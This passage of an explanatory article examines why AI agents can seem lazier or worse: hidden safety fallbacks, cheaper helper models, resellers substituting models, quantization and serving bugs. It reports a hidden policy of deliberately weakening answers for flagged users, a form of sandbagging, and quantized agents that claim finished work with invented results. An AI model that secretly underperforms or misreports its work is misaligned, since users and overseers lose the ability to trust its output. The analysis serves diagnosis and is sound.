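A user in that group could have received deliberately weakened work from a model that seemed to be helping. The model's name in the response would not have revealed this, since Fable 5 was still answering. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model had learned to hold back on AI research. Fine-tuning makes it less clear whether the provider or the weights caused the behavior, but a provider that applies altered weights only to flagged requests is still the cause. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that it never intentionally degraded its models,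 and this was a deliberate exception, though a narrow one that it had published.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. In a statement included in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company reasoned that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms are a real advantage, but when a hidden safeguard does flag a request by mistake, the user has no way to find out what happened.

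According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's apps now show a notice when they send a flagged request to a different model, and a label names the model that answered. Flagged requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 go to Opus 4.8 if they are about offensive cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they are about biology. Opus 5.5 has similar rules.

People can still miss the switch or misunderstand it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a malware report in a project folder could trigger a fallback during ordinary work. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Someone who misses the notice may spend the rest of the day judging Fable 5 by Opus's work. Turning off automatic switching in the settings prevents this, because a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

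In the API, developers have to turn fallbacks on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three traces in the response: the `model` field identifies the model that produced the reply, a `fallback` block marks the handoff, and `usage.iterations` lists each attempt. Checking only one of them can mislead. For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the second model, and their responses contain no `fallback` block. If the models switch partway through a streamed reply, the opening event still names the requested model, so a harness that logs only that event will record the wrong one.

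When a request falls back from Fable 5.1 to an Opus model, the API also drops any earlier reasoning blocks, because Opus models can't read them. This can cause the same forgetfulness as Claude Code's bug that spring.

### Benchmark scores from two models

Fallbacks also complicate evaluation, because one model's score may include another's answers. Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), labels such runs. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a header that reads "anthropic/claude-fable-5 (fallback → claude-opus-4-8)" and a column with the number of fallbacks in each sample.

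Without a fallback, a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a failed attempt. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 5 a set of 200 tasks. The classifiers flag 30, and the model solves 80% of the other 170. Opus 4.8 would solve 60% of the 30 flagged tasks.

| How the evaluator treats flagged tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts refusals as failures | 68% |
| Counts Opus 4.8's answers | 77% |
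| Leaves the tasks out | 80% |

None of these figures is Fable 5's score on all 200 tasks, which nobody can measure while the classifiers are on. The 77% is a fair estimate of what a customer with fallbacks would get. Reporting 68% would wrongly suggest that Fable 5 had given up on 30 tasks.

Inspect supports these fallbacks only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, it ignores the setting and gives a warning. An evaluator who moved the example from Anthropic's API to Amazon's could see the score fall from 77% to 68% with no change in the weights.

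### Helpers on a cheaper model

In October 2025, Catherine Wu, the product manager of Claude Code, announced that the small model Haiku 4.5 "now powers the Explore subagent" (quoted by Willison). Explore searches a project's files and returns a summary, so a user could select Sonnet or Opus and still have Haiku do much of the reading.

Suppose a programmer asks Opus to change how a shop rounds its prices. Opus delegates the search for the relevant code to Explore, which runs on Haiku and finds three of the four places. Opus changes those three and reports that it has finished. In the main log, Opus appears to have skipped a file, but it relied on an incomplete summary. Opus could have checked the search itself, so its own tendencies may still have contributed.

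Anthropic had announced the arrangement, but many users evidently didn't know how often it applied. InfoQ reports that Reddit users complained they could see the delegation to Haiku only in verbose logs. One commenter warned that in automated pipelines the damage could stay hidden until three tasks later. These reports show that Haiku did some of the work, but they don't measure how much worse the results were.

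According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents keep search results out of the main conversation and can save money by running on faster, cheaper models. Since version 2.1.198, the Explore subagent has used the session's model, capped at Opus on the Claude API. Information can still be lost in the handoff because Explore doesn't load the project's standing instructions and returns only a summary to the main model.

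An investigator can measure Haiku's effect by writing two custom versions of Explore that differ only in their model, with one using Haiku and the other inheriting the session's model. Comparing a custom Haiku version with the built-in Explore would isolate the effect less well, because custom helpers have their own prompt and, unlike the built-in Explore, load the project's instructions. Switching off Explore and Plan, another built-in helper, in a third set of runs would show whether the main model does better when it reads the files itself.

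Users of Cursor, another coding product, have made similar complaints. In *Composer 2 is automatically applied*, a user who had selected Opus 4.6 found that Cursor kept starting helpers on Composer 2, which made the task slower and the results worse. Conversely, in *Parent agent overrides subagent model settings*, Cursor's staff confirmed a bug that ran helpers on an expensive version of Opus 4.6 when the user had chosen Composer 2.5. An unexpected helper model is therefore not proof that a company is saving money. Helpers on any model can slow down simple work because the main agent has to wait for them, as GitHub found with its own coding agent.

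### What resellers deliver

Many people reach models through resellers, also called relays, because official access is too expensive or unavailable in their country. A relay decides where each request goes. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relay can charge for a flagship model and send some or all requests to a cheaper one.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to named models with their own credentials and don't document where the requests go. The researchers identified 17, which appeared in 187 research papers. From September to December 2025, they tested eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in total.

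Fingerprinting identifies a model by comparing its replies to a set of questions with those of known models. In a test of 24 endpoints, the closest match at 11 (45.8%) was a different model from the one being sold. At another 3, the closest match was the right model, but the replies differed unusually from the official ones.

| Model sold | Services | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B |
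| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A, E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |

Not all of these mismatches look like attempts to save money. In the last three rows, which cover four endpoints, the matched model is newer or larger than the one sold. Service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash, so it could have served the newer model at a profit. But a reseller has little reason to sell GPT-5 as GPT-5-mini, and the method may have confused these two closely related models. In tests with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than the 11 flagged here.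 However, those tests included no honest endpoint for either of the two "mini" models.

The matches with GLM-4-9B, a small open model, are also doubtful. On competition mathematics, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a 9-billion-parameter model should have done much worse. Fingerprinting picks the closest model on a list, so it produces a match even if the true model isn't listed. The evidence that these endpoints differed from GPT-5 is much stronger than the evidence about which model replaced it.

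A correct match doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services had turned off or reduced its reasoning. The three scores were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or an output limit that the model used up on reasoning. A researcher who bought access from any of the three might have blamed Gemini for carelessness.

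The 45.8% figure applies to three popular services, not to resellers in general. Fang and colleagues used a different method and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Being flagged doesn't prove fraud. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) found that changed settings alone can make such a test reject an endpoint that serves the right model. Statistical tests of this kind need many requests and careful calibration, so an investigator should start with simpler checks.

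### Checking which model answered

The quickest check is to read the `model` field in the raw response. In a coding agent, this usually requires turning on detailed logs and looking at the helpers' requests as well as the main model's. For a streamed Claude reply with fallbacks on, the investigator also needs to read the final event. An unexpected model name in the field is strong evidence of a switch, as in the Codex case.

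A response can name the requested model even when a different model produced it. A reseller receives the response before the customer does, and its software can change the model name from `qwen2.5-7b` to `gpt-4o-mini`. It can also alter the token counts and the stop reason. Encryption doesn't prevent these changes, because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the reseller.

The name a model gives when asked is even weaker evidence. A model's training data may contain replies by other companies' models, so a genuine model can give the wrong name. A substitute can give the right one if the reseller adds "You are GPT-5" to a hidden prompt. If the genuine model gave the expected name 90% of the time and a substitute with such a prompt gave it 99% of the time, getting that name would be slight evidence of substitution.

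Changes in speed and style can suggest when a switch might have happened. The investigator can compare tokens per second, reply length and formatting on similar tasks before and after the suspected time. But heavy load and extra safety checks also slow replies, and a cheaper model isn't always faster. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user estimated on launch day that the new model ran about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and wondered whether load was the cause. A different system prompt can also change the style.

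The best simple test is to repeat the task through the original provider's API with a pinned version, a model name that always refers to the same release. The date in `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` pins it to one release, whereas a provider may later point an undated name to a newer one. The investigator should keep the harness, prompt and effort level the same and alternate several times between the original provider's API and the service under suspicion. Customers who can't get official access could ask a colleague in another country to run the comparison.

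A test for substitution needs tasks hard enough to separate the models. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions (42.9% against 44.6%), but much lower on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%). The test also needs repeating, because a reseller may switch models on only some requests. If it switches on 15% of them at random, there is about a 20% chance that ten requests will all reach the right model. Ordinary work makes a better test than well-known trick questions, which a reseller could recognise and send to the genuine model.

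If the pinned model does careful work and the suspected route doesn't, something about the route causes the difference. It could be a different model, a hidden prompt, or a reduced reasoning setting. If the pinned model cuts the same corners just as often, a switch of models is probably not the cause.

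## Quantization: what lower precision does to a model's work

A host can serve the right model but change its numbers through quantization, which means storing or computing them at lower precision. This saves memory and often time. Developers often publish weights in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 35 gigabytes, plus a little extra for the scales described below.

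### Rounding a weight

A simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight *x* as an integer *q* from −7 to 7, with one scale *s* for a whole group of weights:

*q* = round(*x* / *s*), restored weight = *s* × *q*

With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 is divided by the scale to give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the model computes with 0.3. As *QuantiBias* (2026) notes, rounding moves a weight by at most half the scale, here 0.05. But a weight of 0.93 is above the largest value in the range, 0.7, and becomes 0.7. A larger scale would include it but round every other weight in the group more coarsely. Practical methods therefore use small groups, often of 128 weights. Two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also run sample text through the model to find which errors would affect its output most.

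Removing a bit roughly doubles the rounding error, or increases it even more. To cover the same range with 3 bits (−3 to 3), the scale must rise to 0.23. With 2 bits (−1 to 1), it must rise to 0.7, and the weight of 0.26 rounds to zero.

A provider can quantize three kinds of numbers:

- the weights
- the activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes for each token
- the KV cache, which holds results from earlier tokens so that the model's attention mechanism doesn't have to recompute them. It grows with the conversation.

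### From a rounding error to a different action

Suppose an agent's next token is either "read" or "edit", and each token's score is the sum of three weights. (A real model adds up thousands of products.)

| Token | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.26 + 0.14 + 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 0.7 |
| edit | 0.17 + 0.27 + 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 | 0.8 |

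Rounding moved no weight by more than 0.04, but "edit" now has the higher score. If "edit" had started at 0.4, rounding at this scale could not have put it ahead. Once the model has produced "edit", it completes the edit command, the harness changes the file, and the rest of the session builds on that change.

Quantization seems to affect close decisions most. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) ran a small reasoning model at 16 and 3 bits over identical text and compared the probabilities for each next token. The two versions differed most where the 16-bit version was already uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.92). The tokens with the largest differences included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning, while mathematical symbols showed little difference.

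### Scores at different precisions

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested seven open models on mathematics, science and programming. With the best method for each case, reducing weights, activations and cache to 8 bits lowered scores by less than one percentage point. Reducing only the weights to 4 bits lowered scores by about one point, and reducing them to 3 bits lowered scores by 3 to more than 10 points. Scores fell up to four times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

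Later studies turned to agents. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, included a test of tool use over several turns. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave coding agents competition problems and a tool for running their programs. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents helped simulated customers of a shop and a telecoms company. These results are for quantized weights only, with GPTQ in Lian's rows and AWQ in the others:

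| Study | Model | Task | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning | 48.7% | 47.4% | 32.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% |
| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Tool use | 52.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |
| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Tool use | 55.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Mehboob and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Programming | 13.9% | 10.7% | not tested |
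| Jang and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Telecoms support | 66.7% | 65.4% | not tested |

The loss in programming was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But it amounts to almost a quarter of the problems the model had been solving, and a test with 115 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

Quantization is riskier with long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) found average performance losses below 1% at 8 bits and between 1.8% and 6.9% at 4 bits, depending on the method. With the worst method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59% on finding facts in long multilingual texts, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B lost nothing.

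Results for the KV cache vary even more. Liu and colleagues reduced the cache of a 7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits in two ways. One lowered the model's score by 1.7 points and the other by 57. According to *SAW-INT4* (2026), plain 4-bit rounding of the cache reduced Qwen3-4B's scores to nearly zero but lowered GLM-4.7's only from 77.9 to 77.2. Even 8 bits can be too few. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with an 8-bit cache in every layer scored 1.6% on math problems on which two other models scored 67% and 76%. Keeping the first layer's cache at higher precision prevents the collapse.

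Knowing only that a model is 4-bit gives little indication of how well it will work. Depending on how carefully it was quantized, it may be hard to tell from the original or useless.

### Lazier, or only less accurate?

Most measurements show that quantization lengthens a model's work, whereas a lazy model would reason less, call fewer tools and stop sooner. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's reasoning grew by 5 to 43% at 4 bits, depending on the method, and by 25 to 292% at 3 bits. On one set of programming problems, a 3-bit version averaged 49,609 reasoning tokens, up from 4,692, while its accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. In the tool-use test, the number of calls per task barely changed. Liu and colleagues saw no lengthening at 4 bits, probably because they used the best quantization methods. In Lian's 4-bit results, the largest increases came from plain rounding.

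The small model that Lotfi and colleagues tested got 85.6% of 500 mathematics problems right at 16 bits and 47.0% at 3 bits, while its average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers at 3 bits, it had reached the right solution but then kept reasoning too long and abandoned it. The same thing happened in 19 of its 72 wrong answers at 16 bits.

Agents can also make more mistakes without a visible drop in their scores. When Jang and colleagues quantized Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits, the share of its calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3% on the telecoms tasks. Nearly all of these were real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for airplane mode. The agent's calls per task rose from 7.3 to 9.4, and it recovered from errors just as often. Its score hardly changed because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per task. With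 a limit of two, the gap between the versions would have been 16.7 points instead of 1.3. Only one other of the ten combinations of model and task showed a significant rise in errors, from 0.26% to 1.21%.

A few results do look like laziness:

- Devstral-Small, a coding model, tried to run its code on 42.0% of problems at 16 bits but only 27.0% or 21.4% at 4 bits, depending on the method. However, most of its tool calls were malformed at any precision, and its score did not fall. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B moved the other way. At 16 bits it solved 17 of its 27 successes without running any code, and with AWQ none of its 25.
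- Llama-3.1 70B wrote biographies without a single checkable claim 29% of the time at 16 bits and 52% with one 4-bit method. But *Faithfulness Is Not Free* (2026) reports a model that declined to answer less often with a 4-bit cache, 32% of the time instead of 51%, because it guessed instead.
- Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested models on tool use in Polish. An 11-billion-parameter model scored 71.6% at 3 bits and 4.5% at 2 bits. In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, it answered at the first step with an invented result.

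The last case matches the complaint about agents that claim to have done the work, but it comes from a model that had lost nearly all ability to do the tasks. A smaller model from the same family also failed, but its output was long, with a median of 9,100 tokens. In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, Prejzner planned to count cases in which a model merged two required steps into one, but found none.

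The evidence therefore mainly shows quantized models making errors and doing extra work. Whether a model also does less depends on the model and the quantization method, and below 3 bits its behavior may become unpredictable.

Quantization could still cause apparent laziness indirectly, by lengthening the model's reasoning. In the earlier example of a 3,000-token file and a cap of 8,000 tokens, the file fits if the model uses 4,500 tokens for reasoning. But if quantization lengthens the reasoning by 20%, to 5,400 tokens, only 2,600 remain and the file is cut off. *QUASAR* (2026) measures a related problem, the share of long replies that reach a limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing.

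Quantization might also make an existing bad habit more frequent. The 4-bit Gemma made 1,646 calls to unavailable tools, and only three named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. If the same pattern holds for skipped checks, a model that occasionally edits unread files at 16 bits would do so more often at 4 bits. The habit would come from training, but the provider's quantization would make it more frequent. This is speculation, since the pattern comes from one model on one task, and neither Jang nor Mehboob and their colleagues counted unsupported claims of success.

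### The busy-hour theory

Many programmers, especially Claude users, believe that providers secretly switch to low-precision versions of their models when demand is high. The blog Midwest Frontier AI calls this the "stealth quantization" hypothesis and quotes users who say models get "dumber" or "lazier" at peak times.

A provider could keep a group of low-precision servers and send requests there when the others are full. Storing the cache at lower precision would let each server hold more conversations. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) shrinks the cache for a 200,000-token conversation from 71.9 to 20.3 GiB. In April 2026, Fortune reported outages at Anthropic and stricter usage limits at peak hours. It also cited a memo in which the revenue chief of OpenAI, a competitor, claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. The stricter limits show that Anthropic could also ration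 capacity openly.

Anthropic has repeatedly denied the accusation. In April 2024 its employee Jason Clinton, quoted by Willison, said that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. In a September 2025 status notice, reproduced by Willison (2025), the company said that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand or for any other reason. It repeated the denial in its postmortem later that month. OpenAI took time of day into account when it investigated Codex, and the faults it reported did not include lower precision at busy hours.

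These denials leave some questions open. Clinton was describing Claude 3, and Anthropic now runs its models on three kinds of hardware, so "exactly the same software" is almost certainly no longer true. The later statements don't specify the precision Anthropic uses at quiet hours. A provider could serve a 4-bit version all day from launch without breaking a promise about busy hours.

Outsiders can't inspect the weights on a closed model's servers. They can send the same tasks at quiet and busy hours for several weeks, but a difference would show only that something changed with the hour. The cause could be lower precision, older hardware, tool time limits or a different effort setting, and statistical tests of the replies may not be able to tell these apart. If 4-bit weights lowered an assumed 70% success rate by one percentage point, detecting the drop would take about 33,000 runs at each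 time of day. So if a programmer notices an obvious collapse every afternoon, well-made 4-bit weights are probably not the cause.

Badly quantized models could show an obvious collapse in quality, but they would probably also reason for longer and make more failed tool calls, so they would be a poor way to save capacity. On one test server, Lian and colleagues found that 10% more reasoning cut throughput from 0.055 to 0.047 requests per second. The theory that providers quantize models to save capacity rests on users' impressions and a plausible motive. It predicts the reported laziness badly, though nobody outside the laboratories can rule it out.

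### Models built for low precision

Low precision isn't necessarily a reduction from the developer's release. *ReQAT* (2026) lists the 4-bit weight format that OpenAI uses for its open models among common ways to run a model. DeepSeek used a 4-bit cache during the later training of V4.1-Flash, according to *BitDecoding-FP4*, so the model had a chance to adapt to the rounding. If a developer releases only a 4-bit version, a host that runs it at 4 bits is delivering the full released model.

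A developer that releases a model in 4-bit precision may still have a 16-bit reference for its own tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the released 4-bit version retains a median of 99.52% of such a reference's accuracy over 35 benchmarks. The developer accepted this loss to gain speed and save memory, so the difference isn't evidence that a host has degraded the model. An investigator should therefore first check the precision of the official release.

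### One model at two precisions

If a model's weights are published, an investigator can run the original and quantized versions on the same tasks and keep everything else fixed, including the harness, prompt, effort, sampling settings, software version and output cap. Besides the score, the investigator should record reads per edit, test runs, malformed tool calls, reasoning length, stop reasons and unsupported claims of completion.

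Testers should also run the original model twice to see how much results vary when nothing has changed. When Jang and colleagues repeated a set of 456 episodes, the average score changed by about 1.5 points. Prejzner compared 180 pairs of outputs from identical prompts at temperature zero, and only 100 pairs matched exactly.

Some details can spoil the comparison:

- **Hardware.** Mekala and colleagues had to run 8-bit floating-point versions on newer chips than the other versions, because the older chips don't support that format.
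- **Time limits.** In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), four of five quantized agents finished within one successful run of their originals. The fifth gained four, at least two of them because it generated 41.5 tokens a second instead of 23.3 and so beat the clock.
- **Unfinished runs.** *Jet-QSparse* (2026) describes earlier comparisons that counted only tasks both versions had completed. This would hide exactly the early stopping that users complain about.
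- **The quantization recipe.** Lian and colleagues raised a 3-bit model's average accuracy from 28% to 65% just by calibrating it on mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia text. The test should use the same recipe as the host.

If the agent cuts corners equally often at both precisions, quantization isn't the cause under those conditions. If it cuts corners more often at the lower precision, the provider's use of quantization accounts for the difference, and any corner-cutting that remains at full precision needs another explanation. Only the provider can run this test on a closed model.

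## Serving bugs: Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

Bugs in the software that serves a model can cause bad answers even when the provider runs the right model at the intended precision. In the best-documented case, some Claude users began to complain of worse responses in early August 2025. On 17 September, Anthropic published a postmortem in which it blamed three bugs in its infrastructure.

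| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates on Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Short requests went to servers set up for a context window of one million tokens | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September and fully rolled out by 16 September |
| Token corruption | Tokens that didn't fit the context sometimes got a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for the Opus models; 25 August–2 September for Sonnet 4 |
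| Top-k bug | The search for the most probable tokens sometimes lost the top one | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | 26 August–4 September for Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic found these faults one at a time. In its first notice, which Willison quotes, it attributed problems with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 to a new version of the serving software. On 9 September its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as "resolved". Their dates and models match those of the misrouting and the top-k bug. Three days later Anthropic added that the second had also affected Opus 3. An Opus 3 user who read the 9 September notice could therefore have wrongly blamed the model for the next bad answer.

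### Short requests on long-context servers

From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for the model's upcoming one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests there. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

Anthropic doesn't explain why servers configured for long inputs did worse on short ones. Some methods of extending a context window change how the model encodes each token's position, which can reduce quality on short texts, but Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether Sonnet 4 used one.

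About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. That figure counts people, so it doesn't mean that 30% of answers were bad. The routing was sticky, meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others.

Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each and the router misdirects 1% of the total, or 1,000 requests. If requests are misdirected independently at random, about 63% of users get at least one bad answer, and most of those get only one or two. If the routing is perfectly sticky, ten users get 100 bad answers each and the other 990 get none. The average is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing, ten people will report that the model has become much worse, and nearly everyone who replies will truthfully say that it works fine. The real routing was somewhere between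 the two.

A user can test for such a fault by sending the same tasks through another platform. On Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs didn't affect those platforms. Calling Anthropic's API directly would not have helped, because the API itself was faulty in August 2025. That control works for faults like those of spring 2026, which Anthropic located in its products and not in the API.

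Sticky routing can also spoil the test. A developer whose session is on a healthy server will see no difference between the platforms, however many tasks they run in that session. Spreading the runs over many new sessions makes this less likely. Anthropic doesn't say what tied a user to a server, so using a second account may also help.

### Thai in the middle of an English answer

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its API servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and others got Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors.

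The model's own output becomes its input, so a stray token can also affect the text that follows. If the token lands in a file path, the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist, gets an error and usually tries again. If it lands in a line of code, the tests fail and the agent repairs the line. The final result may then be correct, with a few extra steps in the log as the only sign of the fault.

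The notice that Willison quotes lists "lower intelligence", malformed responses and trouble with Claude Code's tool calls as possible symptoms for Opus 4.1 users. He says the problem lasted 56.5 hours. Malformed responses fit the bug closely, but "lower intelligence" could describe almost anything, including an agent that skips its checks. Anthropic did not publish how often any of these symptoms occurred. It rolled back the change on 2 September and now tests new deployments for unexpected characters.

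### How the most probable token disappeared

Claude's sampler normally uses top-p sampling, so it has to find the most probable tokens before it can choose one. Anthropic's models are too large for a single chip, so the company splits each one across tens of chips or more, which leaves the probabilities on different chips. An operation called top-k collects the *k* most probable tokens. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version that could make mistakes among the least probable candidates but was never supposed to drop the most probable one.

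A different fault came first, a mismatch between two number formats. Claude computes next-token probabilities in the 16-bit format bf16, but the part of the TPU that does this work natively uses the 32-bit format fp32. XLA, the compiler that translates the code into instructions for the chip, may by default run some operations in fp32 because that is faster.

Between 16 and 32, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, while fp32 has steps of about 0.000002. Suppose the two highest-scoring tokens are "read" and "edit":

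| Token | Score in fp32 | Score in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| read | 20.11 | 20.125 |
| edit | 20.08 | 20.125 |

In bf16, "read" and "edit" are tied. The tie does little harm, because a gap of 0.03 makes "read" only about 3% more probable than "edit" at temperature 1. Using different formats for two steps of one calculation can do more. Suppose the first step finds the highest score in bf16, 20.125, and the second keeps only tokens whose fp32 score is at least that high. Then even "read", which set the maximum, fails the comparison. Anthropic's sampler is more complicated, but it failed in a similar way. Different operations identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped.

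The later bug grew out of the repair:

1. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround for that case.
2. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch between bf16 and fp32.
3. On 26 August they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.
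4. But the approximate top-k operation had a bug of its own. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this, and without it the errors reached users.
5. On 4 September they rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5, and on 12 September for Opus 3. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never managed to reproduce the bug there.

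The bug was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic has since switched to an exact top-k operation and runs more of the calculation in fp32, which is slightly slower.

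The compiler had raised the precision of some operations and left others at 16 bits. The errors came from combining the two, not from quantization.

Of the three faults, the top-k bug could most easily have looked like carelessness. As an invented example, suppose an agent is about to change a file and gives "read" a probability of 90%, "list" 6% and "edit" 4%. If the sampler drops "read", the other two keep their relative odds, so "list" rises to 60% and "edit" to 40%. The agent is then ten times as likely to edit the file without reading it first. The rest of the transcript would be fluent and sensible, since "edit" was already a plausible choice. Nobody has shown that the bug actually caused any edit of this kind.

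### Why it took a month

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that gets a file path wrong and then corrects it can still get full marks on a benchmark that grades only the finished program.

The company also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes an average score, as the earlier calculation of sample sizes showed. A test on a correctly configured server also can't reveal that the router is sending customers' requests to a different one. Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could catch such routing errors.

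InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who criticized the "apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test checks one small piece of code, for example whether top-k always returns the most probable token. His criticism is reasonable because such a test needs no benchmark and has no sampling noise. But to catch the bug, the test would have had to run on TPUs with one of the affected batch sizes, and turning on debugging tools could have made the bug disappear.

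Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback, so an engineer could see complaints rising without being able to open the failed sessions. Because of these limits, which protect users, a transcript submitted through Claude Code's `/bug` command helps an investigation more than a forum post does.

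The forum posts also contradicted each other, because what users saw depended on the model, the platform, the date and the server. On 27 August, an Opus 4.1 user on Anthropic's API might have found Chinese characters in a program, while a colleague using the same model through Amazon saw nothing wrong. By 31 August, Opus 4.1 had recovered and Sonnet 4 was at its worst. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't at first connect them to that day's load-balancing change because the change was routine.

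Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, whom InfoQ also quotes, wondered whether serving Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. The 2025 faults partly support his doubt, since two of the three occurred only on TPUs, but the misrouting was unrelated to the type of chip.

### Faults that other providers explained in 2026

In 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI published an account of similar problems with GLM-5, a model that many coding agents use. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users reported garbled text, rare characters and repetition during complex coding tasks. Zhipu could not reproduce these failures in its standard environment. They appeared only when engineers simulated the live service and increased the load, and then in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

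The main cause was a conflict over the KV cache. Zhipu uses separate machines for reading a prompt and for generating the reply. When a request ended early, the generating machine could free that request's cache space for another request while the reading machine was still writing to it. The new request could then continue from a cache that contained some of the old request's data. In a second bug, the model could start computing before its cached data had finished loading. Zhipu fixed both bugs by making each machine wait for the other step to finish.

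Zhipu also found a way to detect the failures as they happen. Its servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. If the model accepts very few, the text is probably garbled, and if it accepts nearly all, the model is probably repeating itself. The servers now stop a reply when the acceptance figures go beyond set limits. Only the provider can see these figures, so customers can't use the test.

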